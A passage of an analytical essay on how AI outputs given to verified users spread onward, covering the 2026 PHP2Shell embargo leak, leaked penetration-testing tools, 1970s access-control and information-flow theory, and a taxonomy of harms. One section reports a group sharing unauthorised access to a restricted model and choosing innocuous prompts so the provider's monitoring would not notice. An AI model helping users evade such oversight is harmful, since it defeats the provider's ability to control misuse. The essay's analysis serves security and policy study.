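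Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, disputes the third reason. He says the vendors had reported people probing for the flaws and trying to exploit them, but that nobody had confirmed a successful attempt. He and Lorenc also disagree about whether Chainguard told anyone. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately, while Adermann says there was no communication with the PHP team.

Barnes thinks Chainguard was wrong, because somebody is always probing, and an embargo that ends whenever this happens would never hold. That seems right about the third reason, but the first is harder to dismiss. Chainguard found the flaw in one evening, using a frontier AI model and a basic prompt, knowing only that something was coming in PHP. If attackers could do the same after reading the forum post, the embargo was protecting much less on Tuesday night than on Monday. Even so, Chainguard gained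 its users about six hours but showed attackers the fix while distributors were still packaging it for everybody else.

Both sides accepted much the same rule. In its notice, quoted in Redmond's *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (2026), PHP reserved the right to release early if details became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared. The two sides disagreed about whether either condition had been met and who was entitled to decide. There were close to a hundred recipients, and any one of them could make the decision for all the others.

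### Did the leak cause the attacks?

The dates don't fit well with the forum post having caused the attacks. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempts came on 17 October and that mass activity began shortly after PHP released the patches. The first attempts therefore came three days before the post. Patches reveal a flaw to anyone who studies them, so the surge would presumably have come on 22 October even if nobody had leaked anything.

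That leaves the attempts of 17 October unexplained. There may have been an earlier leak that never became public. Attackers may also have found the flaws independently, which is plausible given how quickly Chainguard did. Some of the traffic may have come from researchers testing what they had heard, since server logs don't show why a request was made. There isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

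The post left the defenders with less time. Gibler says that people everywhere immediately began hunting for the flaws and trying to build exploits, so the maintainers brought the release forward by a day. They couldn't release immediately because many users would have had no easy way to update without packages from the distributors. But the post also gave administrators some warning. CERT-EU and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to get ready, and PHP published its notice sooner than planned.

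The maintainers' much longer delay came before any of this. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) emphasizes their role, and the PHP Foundation largely accepts the criticism. In 2024 one of its developers noticed the first signs of the problem while fixing something else. The security team drafted several fixes, each with a serious drawback, and work stalled and restarted for months because the team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure". If the team had chosen a fix then, there would have been much less to leak in 2026.

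"Known for two years" is a little unfair, however, because in 2024 the developers had only a theoretical worry and no concrete way to attack. Calif's report of 11 August turned that worry into a demonstrated attack. A small team had kept the worry secret for two years without any known leak, perhaps because few people would have found it interesting. Details of the demonstrated attack were valuable to thousands of people and also had to be shared with a much larger group.

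### How much damage followed

Accounts of the damage differ widely. Ferreira's headline describes the exploit as ravaging servers. On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Sanabria had seen evidence of exploitation in honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers, but no breach of a real organisation. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the whole industry had overreacted.

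Most of these accounts are compatible if we distinguish attempted attacks from successful ones. Attackers clearly tried on a large scale, but few seem to have succeeded in the first weeks. The exception is Ferreira's headline, which goes further than the other accounts support. Sanabria attributes the small number of successes to luck, because the flaws turned out to be very hard to exploit.

The response was disruptive in any case. Greig reports that hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October as a precaution, and TechTarget counts more than 30 British government services among those that shut down. Some of this would have happened without a leak, since the flaws were severe and the patches would have started a race between attackers and defenders anyway. The shutdowns may also be the reason so little went wrong, in which case they were not an overreaction.

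There are two reasons to be careful about the reassuring accounts. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch, which would leave attackers plenty of time. Sanabria also warns that published exploit code is a poor guide to what criminals have, because criminals with a working exploit have little reason to publish it.

*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by 19 November PHP had patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. The rushed release seems to have affected the packaging but not the fix itself, since Daubois dates the final version of the original fix to 18 October, two days before the leak.

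### The Mythos incident was access sharing

A second incident from 2026 looks similar and often comes up in the same discussions. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised people had been using Claude Mythos Preview, the model reserved for Project Glasswing, since the day Anthropic announced it. The group reached the model through access that one member had as a worker at an Anthropic contractor.

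The group could write its own prompts, so this was access sharing rather than the transfer of an output. The contractor was a supplier to Anthropic, not a customer that had passed a check, but the failure was of the same type. Anthropic could close the route, look for the group's sessions in its records and tighten its contractors' permissions. The PHP developers had no such options once Calif's video was on social media, because there was no session to examine or permission to withdraw.

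Monitoring can miss access sharing. According to Bloomberg's source, the group avoided cybersecurity prompts and tried innocuous tasks such as building simple websites, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. One of the two failures can also follow the other. If the group had asked for an exploit and saved it, closing the route would have ended the access sharing, but they would still have had the file.

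### Attack tools sold only to vetted customers

AI access programmes have a short record, but security companies have for years sold penetration-testing tools only to customers they have checked. In both cases, a vetted customer ends up with a file that a stranger could run. The comparison is imperfect, since a tool can be used for years against many targets, while an AI-written exploit stops working on any system whose owner installs the fix.

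Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, has the longest history. Its current owner, Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals mostly use cracked copies with the licence check removed. Google Cloud's *Making Cobalt Strike harder for threat actors to abuse* (2022) identified 34 release versions among the copies Google collected, and noted that the leaked and cracked ones were usually at least one version behind the current release. Fortra's control over updates therefore limited what criminals had, but only slightly, because last year's version of an attack tool still works quite well.

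In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group announced a court order that let them disrupt servers running cracked copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike software. Microsoft linked the ransomware families involved to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024 Europol coordinated a week of police action against the copies. Investigators flagged 690 internet addresses, and service providers took down 593 of them. In March 2025 Fortra reported seeing 80% fewer unauthorised copies than two years before.

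That success shows that efforts to contain a leak can still work after it has happened. But it came more than a decade after the tool's release and required courts, police forces and several large companies. Fortra could count only the copies it saw, and some criminals had meanwhile moved to other tools.

One of those tools was Brute Ratel, which Chetan Nayak developed and first released in December 2020. *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal* (2022), by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes a malicious file containing Brute Ratel that someone uploaded in May 2022 to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. All 56 products rated the file harmless.

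Brute Ratel reached criminals in at least three ways, according to reports by the news site BleepingComputer in July and September 2022. Nayak said that a disgruntled employee of one customer had leaked a licence, which he then revoked. The researcher Vitali Kremez said that former members of the Conti ransomware gang had set up fake American companies to pass the check. By September, criminals were trading a cracked copy on their forums. Nayak said that a security firm had uploaded an intact copy to VirusTotal and that a hacking group had then cracked it.

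A better check on buyers would have helped only against the fake companies. The disgruntled employee worked for a customer that had told the truth, and Nayak could respond only because the software still depended on a licence he controlled. If Nayak is right about the third route, the copy leaked because a defender shared it with other defenders, as security firms do with suspicious files every day. An AI-written exploit is more like the cracked copy than the licensed one, because it normally has no licence to revoke.

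Shellter Elite is a tool that helps security testers get their programs past antivirus software. Elastic Security Labs reported in *Taking SHELLTER* (2025) that criminals had been using it since late April to deliver programs that steal passwords and other data. In July, Shellter's developers confirmed that a company that had recently bought licences had leaked its copy. They said it was the first such incident since they introduced strict vetting in February 2023.

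One leak in more than two years is a respectable result for a vetting process, but it was enough to supply several criminal campaigns. It isn't clear from the developers' statement whether the customer was dishonest, careless or the victim of a theft. Outsiders can't tell these apart, because in each case a file meant for one approved company ended up with criminals.

The developers also complained that Elastic had published without telling them first. They had been about to release an upgraded version, and only a chance delay kept it from going to the customer responsible for the leak. Elastic replied that it had published within about two weeks of noticing the activity. So the developers had trusted a compromised customer for more than two months after the misuse began.

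### The transfers nobody noticed

All these cases became known because someone's actions exposed them. The PHP rumour appeared on a public forum, and criminals used the leaked tools in enough attacks for antivirus companies to collect samples. A verified user who quietly sold one exploit to one careful buyer would probably never appear in the record, and neither would a thief who copied a vulnerability report and used it once before the fix came out. Even in the PHP case, which much of the security industry was watching, nobody has established who told the forum user's source or where the attempts of 17 October came from.

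The count of known incidents also leaves out the transfers that went well, which are probably far more common. Lorenc says that Chainguard was working through hundreds of disclosures like PHP's every day in the three months before October. Reporters don't write about an embargo that holds until the patch comes out. Because the count omits some of the failures and nearly all of the successes, it is very weak evidence of how often a shared result ends up in the wrong hands.

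## Why can a system control who reads an output but not what the reader does next?

A computer system can block someone from opening a file because the request has to go through that system. Once the request is granted, the reader has the content and can retype it or describe it to a friend without going through the system again. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory behind this in the 1970s, while trying to let many people share one machine safely. Their models fit the case of a verified user with an AI output quite well. The models also show which assumptions this limit on control depends on, some of which fail in closed settings.

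### The access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes access control as a table called the access matrix. Each row represents a subject, which is a user or running program (Lampson's term was "domain"). Each column represents an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights to the object, such as "read" or "write". When a program tries to read a file, the system checks the cell and refuses if "read" isn't there.

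Some subjects can also pass on their rights. A subject can use a right without Lampson's copy flag, but can pass it on only if the flag is present. Lampson wrote that without this mechanism, nobody could stop a buggy program from giving away access. The flag is the closest thing in the matrix to a ban on onward transfer, but it restricts only the copying of rights, not the copying of content.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gives an example in which Sam creates a file called Data and lets Joe read it. Joe doesn't own Data, so he can't let anyone else read it. But the rules also let anyone create a file and give other people any right to it except ownership. Joe can therefore copy the contents of Data into a file of his own and let a third person read that. This breaks no rule and doesn't change the access matrix's column for Data, which lists each person's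 rights to the file. Unless the system also restricts where Joe can write, letting him read Data in practice lets him copy it.

Lampson noticed a related weakness in his own rules. A program could not prevent another program under its control from cooperating with an outsider, "for example, from cheating on a test". He suggested requiring an additional right before an outsider could add anything to the controlled program's row. That would work inside the machine, but it would not stop students from talking to each other outside it.

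### Confining a program, and confining a person

Two years later, Lampson (1973) considered a harder case in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer wants to run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program sending that data to the program's owner. The customer can't refuse access, because the program has to read the data to do its job. Lampson called the task of constraining such a program the confinement problem. A developer who gives a verified user an exploit is in much the same position as the customer, because the user needs the content and the developer is worried about where it goes next.

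Lampson listed ways for the program to leak data. It could store the data until its owner next called it, write the data into a file that the owner can read, or send a message. It could also hide information in the bill for its services, or open and close files in a pattern that another program can detect. Finally, it could vary how hard it works the computer so that another program can measure the slowdown. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information. A covert channel may be very slow, but with a suitable encoding it can carry a message reliably as long as the program has any effect on the computer, however small.

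Under Lampson's rules for preventing leaks, a confined program must keep nothing in memory from one call to the next. If it calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too. The customer must be able to determine everything the program puts into the bill and into any covert channel, and the operating system must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. Lampson thought this might be feasible for programs. Because it could take a lot of resources, he also mentioned a less demanding option, limiting how fast the covert channels can leak.

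Little of this applies to people. The researcher who found the flaw would have to forget the exploit when she closed the window. Anyone she discussed it with would have to be either trusted or confined, and so would anyone they discussed it with. Lampson also pointed out that a leak is harder to notice than other failures, such as wrong answers, because it usually leaves the customer with no evidence that anything happened.

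### Labels that travel with the data

The restriction on Data applied to the file, so Joe could get around it by moving the content to a different file. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) attaches the restriction to the information instead. In this model, every file, variable and user is labelled with a security class, and a flow relation specifies where content may go. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. In the military version, the classes from lowest to highest are unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, and content may move only to an equal or higher class.

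Some classes may rank neither above nor below each other. Denning gives the example of a system holding medical, financial and criminal records. Combining a medical file with a financial one produces a result with the class {medical, financial}, which may go only to places cleared for both. In general, a combination gets the lowest class that is at least as high as the class of each ingredient, called the least upper bound. An ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound is a lattice.

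The flow relation has to be transitive. If content may flow from A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to flow from A to C, since otherwise someone could complete a forbidden transfer in two permitted steps. A system that checks every operation has therefore also checked every sequence of operations. In the simplest enforcement scheme, each running program has a class *p*. It may read a file of class *a* only if *a* → *p*, and write to a file of class *b* only if *p* → *b*, so anything it moves from one to the other satisfies *a* → *b*. Once Joe's program has opened a secret file, it can write only to files that are secret or higher, so his trick with the new file no longer works.

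Such a system is hard to build because information can flow without anyone copying it. For example, a program might contain the instruction "if *a* = 0 then set *b* to 0". If *b* wasn't 0 beforehand, anyone who looks at *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was 0, even if the instruction left *b* unchanged. Denning found that some systems of the time missed flows like this. One of them, ADEPT-50, apparently also let a program with top secret clearance write into an existing unclassified file. Denning's own model leaves out covert channels.

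Denning concluded that a practical system needs flow control as well as access control. If the researcher's exploit had a label and her company's mail system enforced labels, she could not email the exploit to a colleague without clearance.

That would also prevent the researcher from reporting the flaw to the volunteers who maintain the software, because content in a lattice only moves upwards unless somebody with the authority to do so lowers its label. Peisert, Bishop and Talbot (2017), in *A Model of Owner Controlled, Full-Provenance, Non-Persistent, High-Availability Information Sharing*, object that models of this kind make everyone who shares something act as a declassification authority at every step. This burden may be tolerable for military secrets, most of which are supposed to stay where they are, but coordinated disclosure consists almost entirely of sending things to people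 with less clearance than the sender.

### Can anyone predict where a right will end up?

Harrison and colleagues proved that no method can work out in every case, from the matrix and the rules for changing it, who could ever get access. This kind of analysis therefore can't replace labels in general.

Harrison and colleagues define a protection system as a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells of the access matrix. If they are, it carries out a fixed list of basic steps, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. A starting matrix is *unsafe* for a right if some sequence of commands could put that right into a cell that didn't already have it, and *safe* otherwise. An owner who can share a file makes almost any matrix trivially unsafe, so Harrison and colleagues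 advise removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. They prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every protection system, starting matrix and right, whether the matrix is safe for that right.

The proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols as they move along a tape. Harrison and colleagues represent each square of the tape by a subject and store the symbols and the machine's current state as rights. Their commands reproduce the machine's steps, so that a particular right appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so no algorithm can decide safety for an arbitrary protection system. The same method gives a single protection system for which no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix.

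Despite this result, someone can still prove that an individual system is safe. An algorithm can decide safety for any system in which every command consists of a single basic step. One also exists for systems whose commands cannot create new subjects or objects, though it probably needs exponential time in the worst case. The paper compares the situation to programming languages, where no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but designers still write unambiguous ones.

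A more important limitation for onward transfer is that the theorem concerns rights. If Sam gives nobody else access, the right to read Data never spreads beyond Sam and Joe, so the matrix is safe for that right even if everyone in the building is reading Joe's copy. Undecidability therefore isn't why developers can't control outputs, and even an algorithm that always answered correctly about rights wouldn't show them where the content had gone.

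### From rights to information

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) introduced what became known as the take-grant model, in which questions about rights are easy to answer, in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*. They observed that people had broken into supposedly secure systems within hours, and that simple rules can interact in very complicated ways. Their model represents a system as a graph in which points are subjects and objects, and arrows between them are labelled with rights. Besides "read" and "write", the model has two special rights, "take" and "grant". A subject with "take" over another point may take any right that point has, and a subject with "grant" over another point may give that point any right the subject has. Subjects can also create new points and remove their own rights.

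These are the only commands, whereas Harrison and colleagues let the designer invent any number of them. A right can then reach someone exactly when a suitable chain of take and grant arrows connects them to a holder of the right. Bishop explains in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that an algorithm can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph, even if users can create any number of new objects.

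A negative answer doesn't mean that the user can't get the information. In *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, Bishop and Snyder (1979) therefore distinguished two ways of acquiring it. Acquisition is de jure when a user reads something on their own authority. It is de facto when the user gets the information, usually with somebody's help, without necessarily getting the authority to read the original.

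Bishop and Snyder illustrate this with two users, Baker and Charlie, who have private files and share a mailbox. Charlie copies his file into the mailbox and Baker reads it there. Baker still has no right to the file itself, and the copy may be inaccurate and won't reflect later changes. In a variation, a third user, Abel, can take Baker's rights, so he reads the mailbox too, while Charlie may believe he is writing only to Baker.

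They add four rules to the take-grant model to describe how information moves.

| Rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Post | One user writes to a place that another user reads |
| Pass | A user reads from one place and writes to another |
| Spy | A user reads from a second user, who is reading something else |
| Find | A user writes to a second user, who writes it on to another place |

Whenever a rule applies, a dashed "read" arrow is drawn from the destination to the source. The arrow means that content can travel from the source to the destination. It grants no permission, and the protection system does not record it.

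### The researcher, the folder and the colleague

Take the researcher from the earlier example, and suppose that she saves the exploit in a shared folder instead of emailing it. Let "write" on the model mean sending it prompts and "read" mean receiving its answers. The access matrix is then:

| | Model | Shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher (verified) | read, write | read, write |
| Colleague (unverified) | none | read |

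Nobody here has a take or grant right, so under the take-grant test the colleague can never acquire any right to the model. As far as access goes, the developer's check has worked.

Now follow the information. The researcher can write to the folder and the colleague can read it, so the post rule applies, and there is a dashed arrow from the colleague to the researcher. The researcher can read the model's answers, and the colleague can now in effect read what she has, so the spy rule applies and adds a dashed arrow from the colleague to the model. The whole path looks like this:

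colleague —read→ folder ←write— researcher —read→ model

The colleague now has the exploit, but the access matrix hasn't changed. He has never logged in, and the cell for his rights to the model is still empty.

Bishop and Snyder proved exactly when such a path exists. Unless the recipient can already read the source, every link has to carry information towards the recipient, and the party that reads or writes at that link has to be a subject. Two passive objects in a row block the path, because a folder can't fetch anything from a model by itself. The path in the example depends entirely on the researcher, the one person the developer approved.

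The path becomes considerably more serious if one cell is changed so that the colleague can also write to the folder. He can then leave questions there, and the researcher can type them into the model. Bishop and Snyder show that all their rules still work with "read" and "write" exchanged, which gives a path from the colleague's questions to the model as well as one from its answers to him. An ordinary folder permission can therefore make passing on an output hard to distinguish from sharing access.

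An algorithm can test for these paths about as quickly as for the transfer of rights. But the developer can't run the test, because it would need the whole graph, including every folder and mailbox at the researcher's company and its suppliers. The developer knows about and controls only the column for the model. It could delete the researcher's entry there, but then she couldn't use the model either.

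The theory is too pessimistic about long paths, since a possible path isn't an actual leak. Bishop and Snyder assume that everybody cooperates fully, which they concede may be prudent but isn't very realistic. They suggest counting how many people would have to cooperate, because a large conspiracy is harder to organise than a small one. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) studies the corresponding problem for rights. The count offers little reassurance in this case, because a leak needs only two people. The researcher only has to save a file where her team normally saves files, and the colleague only has to open it, and they can do this without knowing that they are conspiring.

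### Asking the source before each release

Intelligence agencies have long had a rule aimed at this problem, under which a document marked ORCON (originator control) may go to a new reader only if the originator approves. *Originator Control in Usage Control* (Park and Sandhu, 2002) extends the definition to any new document that contains the original. If Sam creates a document and gives Joe a copy, ordinary discretionary access control makes Joe the owner of that copy and lets him decide who reads it, while originator control leaves the decision with Sam. Originator control is also more flexible than lattice-based access control, because Sam can approve one person and refuse another with the same clearance.

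McCollum, Messing and Notargiacomo (1990) proposed a computerised version for defence and intelligence data, in which nobody could give others access without the owner's agreement. According to Park and Sandhu, the earlier schemes rely on a central authority that checks every request against a list that recipients can't change. These schemes therefore work only within a closed domain, where every reader's access goes through that authority.

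Outside such a domain, the checking has to happen on the recipient's own machine. In Park and Sandhu's design, the content is sent in an encrypted container, and every recipient needs a special program to open it. The program checks for a licence, signed by the originator or a delegate, that lists what the recipient may do, and it can disable saving or printing. To read the researcher's exploit, the colleague needs his own licence. The developer could issue it directly, or give the researcher a ticket that lets her issue licences to others on the developer's behalf.

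The container protects the content only if the user cannot tamper with the program. Park and Sandhu describe the program as tamper-resistant but admit that it is still not easy to build one that remains trustworthy on a hostile machine. The owner of a computer controls its hardware and operating system, and the program has to decrypt the content to display it. A single recipient who gets around the program can then distribute the content as an ordinary file without the container.

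Exploits are harder to contain because the researcher needs to run the code against a test copy of her product. A container that allows this has to let the code out, at least into the test system. A container that only displays the code would be safer, but she would have trouble showing that the flaw is real.

How practical this is depends largely on who runs the recipients' machines. Park (2001) notes that an organisation can easily customise its own staff's computers, but has only limited control once several organisations are involved. He puts dissemination to between 1 and 100 recipients in the category where leaks are least tolerable. The PHP embargo had about that many recipients, but they were separate companies, and it is hard to imagine all of them installing the same locked-down viewer during an emergency.

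### Memory, speech and photographs

Even a perfect program cannot control what a reader does with the output on the screen. Peisert and colleagues propose a very strict system that lets only machines with measurably secure controls handle the data and records every access and copy. They acknowledge that a recipient could still photograph the screen with a film camera and mail the prints to someone. Their model also excludes recovery from leaks.

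They do point out, encouragingly, that this kind of copying takes more work as the amount of data grows. Emailing a huge file takes a few commands, while photographing it takes a great many pictures. Stealing a hospital's entire patient database this way would take a long time.

The most important restricted outputs can be short. A description of a software flaw may fit in one photograph, or in one sentence that the researcher remembers and repeats in conversation. Even a hint may be enough, as it was when Chainguard found the PHP flaw. No label or container can track a hint, because the person who gives it doesn't have to copy anything.

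When four conditions hold, no check on who may read an output can guarantee where it ends up. The reader must be able to see the content in a usable form, have a way of communicating that the system doesn't control, and be willing to pass the content on or careless enough to do so by accident. What they can carry away must also be enough to help the recipient. Tracing leaks afterwards may make the reader less willing to share the content, but they can still do so.

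Closed settings weaken these assumptions one at a time. An organisation can keep the output on a computer without a network connection, in a room where phones are banned. This prevents photographs and file transfers, so readers can take away only what they memorise. A reader would struggle to memorise ten thousand lines of code but could easily remember the name of a vulnerable function. A small team of people who know each other may also be less likely to talk. Labels with sharing instructions make less difference because readers can ignore them.

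The most effective change may be to show the user less. If a system tests an exploit itself and reports only that the flaw is real, the user has no exploit to pass on. That is enough for a manager deciding whether to take a server offline, but the person writing the fix needs to know where the flaw is and what triggers it. With those details and a capable model of their own, they may be able to write the exploit again.

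## Which harms depend on who receives the help, and which on the content existing?

No check on who receives an output can guarantee where it ends up, and the harm it does when it reaches someone else varies a great deal. If a user asks a model for a friend's address and then leaves it on a café table, hardly anyone who picks it up could do harm with it. Leaving a working exploit there would be much worse. And if a user has a model make a sexual image of a real woman without her consent, some philosophers think he has wronged her even before anyone else sees it.

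Three tests help to sort such cases:

1. Would the harm occur if only the first recipient ever held the output?
2. Would it occur if a random stranger held it instead?
3. Would it occur if nobody but its maker saw it?

The maker is whoever prompted the model. The maker is often also the first recipient, so the third test assumes that he only looks at the output. The tests apply to each harm separately, because a single output can cause several harms for which the tests give different results.

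### Five cases

A home address is the clearest case of harm that depends on the recipient. A stalker can use it to wait outside someone's door, while a friend can use it to send a birthday card and a random stranger has no interest in who lives there. Checking users could prevent this harm in principle, but the developer would have to check the user's relationship to the person at the address. A stalker may have a genuine passport and a respectable job, and neither reveals that the woman he is asking about moved to get away from him.

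The harm from dosage information, such as how much of a common medicine is dangerous, also depends on the recipient. A clinician needs the information to treat patients safely, but a person in crisis might use it to hurt themselves. The harm depends more on the recipient's state at the time than on who they are, and a nurse who passed an identity check in January could be in crisis in June.

A security researcher who keeps a working exploit to herself does no harm with it, and most strangers wouldn't know how to run it. But a few strangers have the skill and willingness to attack with it, and it doesn't matter which of them gets it. An attacker needs no prior connection to the victims, because the exploit works against anyone who runs the unpatched software.

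The sexual image is the only one of the five for which the answer to the third test may be yes. Sharing it causes further harms. Humiliation at work depends largely on whether colleagues see the image, whereas any blackmailer who can contact the victim could use it against her.

The false accusation is unusual because the harm depends on who receives it, but the recipient doesn't have to mean any harm. Suppose a model writes a convincing but false report that a teacher stole school funds. Nothing happens if the only reader is the teacher's sister, who knows it is false, but the teacher may lose his job if the only reader is the head of the school. An honest and conscientious head can do the damage by believing the report and acting on it, so checking that readers have good intentions would not protect the teacher.

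| Output | Only the first recipient has it | A random stranger has it | Only the maker sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | Harm if the recipient is a stalker | Almost never | No |
| Dosage information | Harm if the recipient is in crisis | Rarely | No |
| Working exploit | Harm if the recipient is an attacker | Occasionally, and any attacker will do | No |
| Sexual image made without consent | More harm if the recipient knows the victim | Some harm, such as blackmail | Disputed |
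| False accusation | Harm if the recipient believes it and has power over the accused | Little | No |

### Why two classes are not enough

The harm from an exploit is hard to classify as either recipient-dependent or existence-dependent. It depends on who receives the exploit, because a researcher would report the flaw and a criminal would use it. Once several thousand people have the exploit, it hardly matters who received it first, so the harm looks existence-dependent. But an exploit that the researcher keeps secure hurts nobody, so its existence alone isn't enough to cause harm.

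The exploit belongs in a middle class, which we can call any-misuser harm. Harm in this class requires someone with bad intentions to have the content, but it doesn't matter who. Much of what developers reserve for verified users seems to belong here, including exploits and many of the more sensitive laboratory protocols.

Let *H* be the set of people able and willing to do harm with an output, and let *R* be the set of people who have it. For the address, *H* may contain only one person, while for the exploit it contains interchangeable attackers all over the world. In both cases, the harm requires at least one person to be in both *H* and *R*, whereas a purely existence-dependent harm doesn't require anyone to be in *H*.

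Wybitul's premise that the harmfulness of such a request depends on who is asking is true when the model answers. It stays true for the address but becomes less true for the exploit with every copy. Wybitul's method for sorting knowledge suits the middle class better than this premise does. Experts would split a dangerous activity, such as growing a pathogen, into components like procurement and purification, then assess how often each component enables harmless or harmful applications. This roughly estimates how common members of *H* are among the people who might want the content. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since its schedules list precursors as well as weapons. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may split only into parts that harmless work also needs.

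Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, drew a similar distinction between two of the many ways true information can lead to harm. An *enemy hazard* arises when information strengthens an existing or potential enemy, as when an opposing army learns where troops are hidden. A *development hazard* arises when progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences, for example because they lend themselves to abuse by "a wide range of individuals, groups, or states". Enemy hazards roughly correspond to harms that depend on who receives the information, while development hazards include accidents and many of the harms that any misuser could cause.

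The match isn't exact. Bostrom calls the boundary somewhat vague, and one of his example adversaries is a burglar who knows where the money is and when the owners will be home. Any burglar could use that information, so this example belongs in the middle class. Bostrom also deliberately leaves out false information because many of the ways it causes harm are obvious. The typology therefore doesn't cover false accusations or fake sexual images, although a language model can produce convincing falsehoods with very little effort.

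### Does dependence on the recipient fade?

The main argument for the middle class is that if content is permanent and effortless to copy, the number of people who hold it can grow over time but never shrink. Each new holder is another chance for it to reach someone who would misuse it. A careful first recipient helps, but matters less as copies spread, until the harm depends almost entirely on the content existing.

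Suppose, as an invented example, that in a population of a million people, 100 would attack somebody with the exploit and one is stalking the person at the address, and that copies reach people at random. If *n* people hold the exploit, the chance that at least one is an attacker is about 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. The chance that the stalker is among *n* holders of the address is *n* divided by a million.

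| People who hold it | Exploit has reached an attacker | Address has reached the stalker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

The exploit is more likely than not to have reached an attacker once about 7,000 people have it, while the address has to reach half the population before the person who would misuse it is as likely to have it. Both columns end at 100%, so recipient-dependent harm also stops depending on who first received the help if copies spread far enough. That takes much longer, and in practice most addresses never spread that far.

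In practice, copies don't spread at random. The researcher shares her exploit with colleagues, who are much less likely than strangers to be attackers, so the true risk from the first hundred copies is probably lower than in the table. But attackers search for exploits, and the stalker searches for the address, so a single copy on a public website may be enough for him, even if only a dozen other people ever read the page.

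The argument also has a gap, because the set of holders can stop growing even if it never shrinks. Ten people can share a secret and never tell anyone else. The first recipient eventually stops mattering only if copies keep spreading beyond the people who were meant to have them. How often copies leak is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between a small laboratory and an embargo with a hundred members.

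Bostrom discusses a military version of this assumption, in which a country with the best weapons expects its discoveries to leak eventually and plans to stay ahead by making new ones. The rate of leakage may depend on how far ahead the country is. If it can't keep a secret lead of more than about one generation over its rivals, inventing faster only speeds up everyone's progress without extending that lead. Something similar could happen to access programmes, because the further a restricted model is ahead of the public ones, the more its outputs are worth to people who can't get them otherwise.

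Even when copies do spread, the argument fails for several kinds of content.

Some content expires: an address stops being useful when the person moves, and an exploit loses its targets as owners install the fix. *H* then shrinks while *R* grows, and the amount of harm depends on which happens faster. The choice of first recipient matters a great deal here, because a researcher who promptly reports the flaw is the reason the exploit expires. But expiry is often incomplete, as with the PHP servers that may never get the patch.

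Who receives an answer can matter even when the content is already public. Anyone can look up the dangerous dose of a common medicine, but getting the figure from a model spares a person in crisis the search, and perhaps the second thoughts they would have had while searching. The fading argument implies that the recipient no longer matters once the content is public, because it treats harm as a result of having the content. It doesn't account for harm that results from being given the content at a particular moment.

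Public content can also be dangerous to pass on because of what Bostrom calls an *attention hazard*. An adversary has to find the methods that work among countless ways to do harm, and drawing attention to an especially potent idea makes that search easier, even if the idea is already in print. A model that picks out the most promising of a hundred published methods therefore adds information that could help an adversary, even though it reveals nothing secret. Clumsy attempts at suppression can draw attention too, since people assume that a secret must be valuable.

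Some content is also usable by very few people. An exploit for a program that only one company runs is worthless to most criminals, and a design that only a national laboratory could build is worthless to nearly everyone. Such content could reach a million people without reaching anybody in *H*. This is less reassuring if the few people who can use it are looking for it, as the stalker is. *H* can also grow without any more copying, because better tools let more people use the same file. Bostrom observes that a "suitably prepared developer" may need only a general idea and can work out the details. More people become suitably prepared as AI models improve.

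Finally, the argument doesn't apply to continuing help, which a saved transcript can't provide and the developer can withdraw at any time. The user's identity matters for as long as that help continues. How much of the benefit comes from the conversation and how much from the saved text is a separate, empirical question.

The argument is therefore strongest for content that stays useful, isn't public, works without further help, and could be used by many people. A general technique for hiding malicious programs from antivirus software would probably qualify. The argument also holds for the exploits that defenders find and report every day until there is a fix, after which it becomes increasingly wrong.

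### The norms of the setting

Unlike the three tests, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* gives a reason to object to a careless transfer that happens to turn out well. On this view, a flow of information is right or wrong according to the norms of its setting, which govern who may pass on what kind of information, about whom, to whom and on what terms. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but writing to the patient's employer about it violates the norms of medicine, even if the employer throws the letter away unread.

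We can apply this to each onward transfer separately. A friend who was given an address to send a card may pass it to another friend who is organising a party, but shouldn't add it to a marketing list. The researcher who sends her exploit to the colleague responsible for the product follows the norms of coordinated disclosure, even though more people then have it. If she sold it to a broker who keeps his customers secret, she would break those norms, even if the buyer never used it.

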